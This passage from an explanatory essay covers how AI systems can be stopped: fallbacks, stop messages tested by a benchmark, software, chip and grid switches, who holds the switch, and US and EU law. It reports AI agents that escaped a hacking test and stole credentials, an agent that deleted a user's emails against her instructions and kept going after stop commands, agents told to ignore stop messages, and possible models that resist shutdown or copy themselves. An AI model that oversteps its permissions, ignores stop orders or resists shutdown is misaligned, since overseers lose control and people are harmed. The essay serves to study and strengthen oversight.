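A physical breaker helps with the fourth way a stop can fail. The list is useful for checking a plan, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't quantify any of the six failures or say how they combine, so it doesn't show how often stops fail in these ways.

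Harm can continue even when nothing is left running, because other people or systems have already acted on what the machine produced. Suppose a model draws up a table of drug doses with an error in it, and three hospitals copy the table into their own software. Switching off the model prevents a second faulty table but leaves the first in use. Ending OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 could not have made the credentials taken from Hugging Face secret again. People still have to cancel stolen credentials and tell the hospitals about the error. Like a carmaker's recall, this depends on a record of who received what.

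Errors can also breed further errors. Suppose each faulty result leads other people and systems to produce *r* more on average. One original error then leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

faulty results, provided that *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *r* is 0.9, it is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the errors can go on spreading long after someone has switched off the source. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop of this kind in which a communications failure delays repairs and the delay prolongs the failure. They stress that such loops may also die out, and that spare equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can interrupt them. Measures like these lower *r*, which a faster switch cannot do.

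### What the hardware gives away

A defender of the off switch can answer much of this by pointing out that a copied file does nothing until somebody loads it into computers that can run it, and for a large model such computers are scarce. The model with a trillion weights needs at least a terabyte of fast memory. If a specialised AI chip holds 100 gigabytes, running the model takes ten chips working together, which hardly anyone has at home. Running 10,000 copies takes 100,000 chips. At about a kilowatt each, they would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Their owner will have signed a contract for the electricity and will probably know who is using the chips.

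So most of the activity of the largest models happens at known locations, where people can go and stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that shutting down a model on known infrastructure is often practical and effective. They add that a system spread over many machines can still be controlled if its operators have arranged in advance how to isolate the parts and who may order a shutdown.

The reply works best for very large-scale activity. Ten chips are easy to overlook in a data centre with 100,000 chips and thousands of customers. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Finding the computer also doesn't reveal which hospitals copied the table.

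### Butler on machines that people cannot give up

People may know where a machine is and have the right to stop it, yet still feel unable to. Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), a novel that developed from "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article he wrote in New Zealand in 1863. The novel's narrator visits a country whose people destroyed their more complicated machines about 500 years earlier, after reading a treatise that the narrator translates.

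The treatise considers something close to the off-switch argument: people might say that machines exist only because they are useful, and that a machine which fails to serve people "is doomed to extinction". It answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It claims that if people suddenly lost every machine, down to knives and clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, they would be extinct in six weeks. It concludes that it is too late to abolish machinery altogether, but that people should soon destroy every machine they can do without, because waiting will only increase the suffering.

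*Erewhon* is a satire, so it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. His six-week figure is weak evidence about AI, because switching off one machine leaves the others running. A fairer test is to ask what the users of a particular service would do without it for an hour, a day and a month. People who lose a chatbot for a day can write their own e-mails, and a software company without its coding assistant works more slowly. A bank without its fraud model is in trouble within minutes, but it still has telephones, staff and other computers.

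Two parts of Butler's case hold up better. One is that dependence grows without anybody choosing it. If the bank's model works well for several years, the bank will stop hiring fraud investigators and let its older software lapse, and each decision will look sensible at the time. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about organisations in general, which may keep their legal authority and physical access to the switch but find it harder and harder to intervene because they have no workable alternative.

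Competition can also discourage people from switching off a machine. Butler's author says that anyone who neglects machinery falls behind his rivals. A bank that switches off its model may lose customers to banks that leave theirs on. Every bank might accept a stop that applied to all of them, but none might be willing to go first.

Dependence also affects people who weigh the decision perfectly, because the more it costs to stop, the higher the chance of disaster must be to justify stopping. Suppose the possible loss is $500 million. If the bank has no alternative to its model, and a day without it costs $50 million, it should stop only when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If it has kept an older filter in working order, and a day on that costs $5 million, the threshold falls to 1%, so the bank can justify using the same switch on much weaker evidence.

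Butler's own remedy was to give up machines early, while that is still possible. In the novel, even this involved a civil war over the machines that is said to have killed half the population, and a movement to bring them back nearly succeeded.

### Keeping a stop affordable

A less drastic remedy is to keep the machine but also have a *fallback*, which is whatever does the essential part of the work while the machine is off. The fallback doesn't have to be as good as the machine. The bank might accept small payments, refuse very large ones, and have people check some of those in between.

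A fallback has to survive whatever has gone wrong. Units 2 and 4 at Fukushima each had an air-cooled generator that apparently survived the flood, but water damaged the basement switchgear that connected these generators to the plant, so both units lost power. A bank could make the same mistake by running its older filter in the same data centre as the model, or by replacing the model with another supplier's product built on the same model.

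In a *staged shutdown*, people turn off parts of a system in a planned order so that the essential parts keep working longest. After the tsunami, the operators of unit 3 still had batteries, and they switched off less important equipment to make them last. The plant's designers assumed that batteries would last eight hours in a blackout, but those in unit 3 lasted about 30. This did not save the reactor, but core damage began 40 hours later than in unit 1, which had lost its batteries almost at once.

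For the bank's model, the stages might look like this:

1. Withdraw the model's power to accept or refuse payments, but let staff go on seeing its advice.
2. Move payments to the fallback, beginning with a small share and watching for trouble.
3. Stop the model.
4. Cut the power to its computers, if there is a reason to.

The order matters because the model does its damage by acting on payments, and the first step stops that within seconds. The remaining steps can then take hours without much risk. However, each stage also warns the model, which is dangerous if it might resist. A cut-off timer outside the model's reach, like the one on a braking saw, can limit this danger.

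Plans like these go out of date unless people practise them. At Fukushima nobody had written a procedure for losing both the generators and the batteries, so the operators of units 1, 2 and 4 had to improvise after the power failed. Skills also disappear as people leave. If a fifth of the staff who can check payments by hand leave every year, and nobody trains their replacements, only about a third will remain after five years.

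If the bank rehearses by actually switching off its model for an hour each month, the model is off for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of the year. These rehearsals keep staff in practice and can expose connections missing from the system diagrams, such as a program that switches to another supplier's model without alerting anyone. Rehearsals carry some risk, so managers prefer to hold them when little can go wrong. But a fallback that works at 4 a.m. on a Sunday may still fail under heavier demand, such as at noon on the last Saturday before Christmas.

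## How AI systems can be switched off today, and who holds the switch

A bank that rehearses switching off its own fraud model owns the switch. Other people may need to stop a model that runs on somebody else's computers, and a government may want to stop one whose owner refuses to. Engineers have built or proposed off switches in four places, listed here from nearest the model to furthest away: a message in the text it reads, software around it, circuits in its chips, and the power supply of the building. A switch further from the model is harder for the model to interfere with, but it usually stops more of other people's work.

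### A stop message in what the model reads

Hugging Face could not switch off the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, because it controlled only its own systems, including any text the agents read there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether a website's owner can stop an agent by putting a message on a page. Like the Interrupt key on the Model 30, such a message works only if the program responds to it.

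Their benchmark, KillBench, has 550 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and probing websites for weaknesses. Each agent saw the message on the second page it visited. The main score excludes tasks that an agent refuses before seeing the message. If an agent refuses 60 of 100 tasks on its own, and the message immediately stops it in 30 of the other 40, the score is 75%.

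Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message. AutoGuard, which came from an automated search for text that leads an agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate, had the highest average score, at 47%. A handwritten command to stop scored 46%, a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws scored 23%, and a string of characters optimised against a different model scored 4%. Scores also varied widely between models, with an average over all the messages of 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4.

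When an attacker expected such messages and instructed the agent to ignore them, AutoGuard's average fell from 57% to 16%, and the command's from 63% to 8%. All these scores are upper limits, because the test guaranteed that the agent saw the message, which a real website can't do.

The messages stopped honest agents as well. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 250 ordinary tasks on pages with and without a message, and compared the results with the share of all harmful tasks that each message halted at once:

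| Message on the page | Harmful tasks halted at once | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Command to stop | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised characters | 6% | 48% |

A shop that put the command on every page would turn away nearly all its customers' shopping agents and stop about half of the malicious ones. Lee and colleagues suggest using messages only where most of the harm happens, such as on payment pages. They ran each test once, and the ordinary tasks on only one model, so the exact figures could change. But the gap between 79% and 22% is too wide to be due to chance.

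### Software outside the model

In March 2026 an AI agent deleted e-mails in bulk from the inbox of its user, Summer Yue, although she had told it not to act without her approval. Yue's job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave as intended. Fortune (2026) reports that she repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it continued until she did "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". Ending the program, unlike typing instructions to the model, did not depend on how the model responded.

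People can withdraw an agent's permissions as well as end its program. The agent may keep running, but it can no longer read the files or place the orders that those permissions covered. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it. An administrator can then cancel the agent's identity without locking out the person. The specialists also recommend sending all of an agent's requests through a gateway, a program that can look for and block unusual behaviour.

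Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies' experiments with layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut off the resources they need. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched Sentry, a product designed to quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries.

Most of this separation is enforced by software, and OpenAI's agents got past barriers of that kind in July. Withdrawing an agent's permissions also depends on having a complete list of its access. An agent that has stolen a password or opened an account nobody knows about keeps that access after an administrator cancels everything on the list.

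People also have to end the right program. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the code that gives the model its task and memory and passes on its requests. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines long and, like the program that bought supplies for a factory, can switch to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. This goes too far, since a harness does nothing without a model, and only a few companies run the most capable ones. If all of them refused it, the agent would have to use a weaker model.

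### A switch inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a switch that no program on the chip could rewrite. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction, and does it only while it has a current authorisation. It works like this:

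1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends the result back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
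5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job until another licence arrives.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so people can't reuse it. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so somebody who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would let them write licences.

Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, in which chips stop working unless they keep receiving licences. Petrie made "off" the default because a command to switch off might never arrive. A thief who shields stolen chips from radio signals and keeps them off the internet also blocks the licences, so the chips soon stop. Unplugging a chip to steal it also resets its allowance to zero.

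An attacker usually needs to find only one way into a computer system, but to defeat Petrie's design he has to get round every block without damaging the circuits beside it. If he succeeds with each block 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, he unlocks a chip with 1,000 blocks about once in 23,000 tries. The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

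The attempts may not be independent, though, because a way of forging licences would defeat every copy of the same circuit at once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. A stolen signing key would also defeat every block that accepts it.

The design is meant mainly to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. A more ambitious aim is to withstand a government that physically possesses the chips. The design is less useful against a dangerous program on chips that already have permission, because the authoriser must first learn of the danger and then wait for the allowance to run out. A licence lets a chip run any program, but Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models only.

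Petrie does not report a working chip with these blocks. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, names engineering as the main barrier to controls of this kind. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses security hardware in existing chips. This version would be quicker to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat in one place.

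New chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. Luke Emberson and David Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued, and every new chip had the switch from a certain date, chips without it would provide half of the total after ten months and about 8% after three years. But the old chips would still work, and anyone who needed only as many chips as people use today could keep using them until they wore out.

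### The power supply of the building

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, also quoted in the Arizona Daily Star article, says that cutting the power to one data centre could be "trivially easy". It probably is for the building's owner, but it is much harder for a government. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully.

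They treat the grid as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or user company | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it or cancel its permissions | Developer or cloud company | It has access that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's computers |
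| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet companies | One connection is overlooked |
| Cut off the electricity grid | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the building running |

Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut does not interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. The utility's breaker is completely physically isolated from the model, but it controls only one of the building's power supplies. IBM solved the same problem on a smaller scale by wiring its emergency switch to the server's battery as well as the mains. A government could require a similar switch for generators, but someone would still have to operate it, and it might then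 be harder to keep a hospital's data centre running through a power failure.

Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful in mid-sized emergencies. They imagine a firm that adapts a licensed model for hacking and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends false records to its own firm. The model's developer has no control over the agent or the hardware. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, but in a case like this they would probably have to go to court.

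Even an unreliable power switch may be worth having. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the failures of a power switch are only partly correlated with those of software or chip controls, because some of their causes differ. A flaw in a cloud company's software, for example, does not jam a circuit breaker. But the essay's argument applies best to very large sites, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

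### Whose switch it is

Anyone who needed to stop a System/360 was usually standing next to it. An AI service may have millions of users in many countries, and shutting it off can protect some of them and harm others. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without being clear about who would use them, what they would shut off, or when.

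In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos and Fable. The government feared that attackers would use them to find weaknesses in other computer systems. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic had no way to separate American users from the rest, so it had to disable the models for everyone. British customers lost access without warning.

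An attacker who stole the key in Petrie's design could write unlimited licences, so Petrie proposes requiring several keyholders to sign each licence together. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, so he also proposes keeping backups in several places.

Requiring more signatures on a licence protects against theft but makes blackmail easier. If there are *n* keyholders and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief needs *k* keys to run chips without permission, and *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can stop every chip by refusing to sign. With five keyholders and three signatures, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one keyholder can stop every chip, or threaten to.

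A government could misuse the switch against a company it dislikes or against another country's economy. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* raised this objection to an earlier proposal for chips with renewable licences, and warned that the switch would be an attractive target for hackers. The usual reply is to publish rules limiting when officials may use the switch and to let a court review each use. This helps where courts are independent, but a foreign customer may have no standing in them.

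The Free Software Foundation campaigns for users' control over their own software. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that Greg Farough, the foundation's campaigns manager, accepts the need for a kill switch but doesn't trust the companies that make the models to control it, or even an independent organisation to verify it. Christine Hall, who wrote the report, takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch. That would have helped Yue but not Hugging Face, because the user in that case was OpenAI, which did not know about the attack.

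A false alarm could stop services that people rely on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. One remedy is to slow or restrict a system before stopping it. Another is a local override, which would let people on site keep a system running despite a remote shutdown order. A hospital could use one to finish moving its patients to a fallback.

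However, an on-site override that works for anyone holding the chip would also work for a thief, which would defeat the switch. A designer could limit the override to registered sites and to a few hours. Petrie's design has a milder protection. Its licences last for days, so a broken connection does not immediately stop licensed chips. Longer licences also give a dangerous program more time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, so a three-day licence issued just before the attack began could have outlasted it.

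Nvidia publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a permanent flaw that users could not control and hackers could exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers may not want chips that somebody else can turn off. Petrie's reply is to let outsiders examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. These checks could show that the blocks do what their designers claim, but could not reassure a buyer who distrusts the keyholders. Chip makers also don't have to accept the blocks unless a law or their customers demand them.

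### One switch for a country, or for the world

All of these switches stop particular machines. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" more broadly, to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and believe that AI development on its present course is likely to end in human extinction. They ask people who disagree to support at least keeping the world's option to stop.

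Such a switch could have several levels, each restricting different activities for different lengths of time. A first version might cover only the United States. Much of it would involve tracking where the specialised chips are and monitoring what they do. Barnett and Scher leave several questions open, including who should hold the switch, how many false alarms to accept to avoid pressing it too late, and whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it.

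Proposed holders of the switch include the US government, a coalition of countries and the UN Security Council. Giving it to the Security Council recalls Good's hope in 1962 that the United Nations would control a single intelligent machine, and it faces the same difficulty in getting countries to agree. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a decision, so what happens by default could matter as much as who holds the switch. If the council had to vote to stop AI development, one veto would let it continue, whereas one veto would stop development if chips needed a licence that the council had to renew.

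Barnett and Scher recognise that someone might seize the switch to take power illegitimately, or that an AI system might use it to shut off its rivals. They propose a treaty that many countries enforce together, with the same obligations for all. They argue that this runs less risk of authoritarian control than a single country winning a race to build advanced AI and then imposing a halt on everyone else. That comparison is plausible, but it leaves out the option of having no global switch. They reject that option because they think AI is so dangerous, and a reader who doubts this will find their argument much weaker.

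Countries have set some precedents by banning biological weapons and phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher admit that neither case is a close match, because AI is likely to be extremely useful right up until people would have to stop.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, both the European Union and California had written rules about stopping AI systems, but much of this was not yet in force. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The article does not require the button to bypass the system's own software.

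These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the National Law Review reported that month.

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training itself and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people held. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill, and that the complaints included "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

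SB 53, which California adopted a year later, is mostly about information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law also protects employees who report risks, but it does not give the state the power to order a shutdown.

On 18 September, after the intrusions of summer 2026, Newsom asked a panel of experts to consider a kill switch, an idea he had previously vetoed. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations. Companies would have to prepare procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic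 releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

The proposal addresses several objections to a government switch. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. The developer would bear the losses from a mistaken shutdown until the court ruled, which is reasonable if a few days' delay could be disastrous.

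Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would also plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and that independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state's experts admit that it would be hard to stop models already running on outside servers. The recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

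At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its most severe risks. The promise commits them to a decision but does not require any device for carrying it out, although newspapers called it a kill switch. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could include an off switch in its internal controls, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

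The most direct proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks the government is unlikely to be able to use such a power in time. He also expects that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. This second point is weaker than the first, because a company that obeys the law can still lose customers after an accident, which gives it a reason to do more than the minimum.

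Kyler (2026) writes in *Legislation to control AI is promising* that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports, which are a large part of California's plan. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. On 16 September, opponents in the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate "emergency button" bill. Colgan and colleagues complain that such proposals settle who may decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out that decision.

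In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, with the session due to end on 3 January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. On that description, a system in its first year on the market might fall outside the bill, however capable it was. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, more than five times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack. Even so, the bill might not have applied to it, because incidents during structured testing are excluded and the agents had escaped from a test that used a model OpenAI had not yet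 released.
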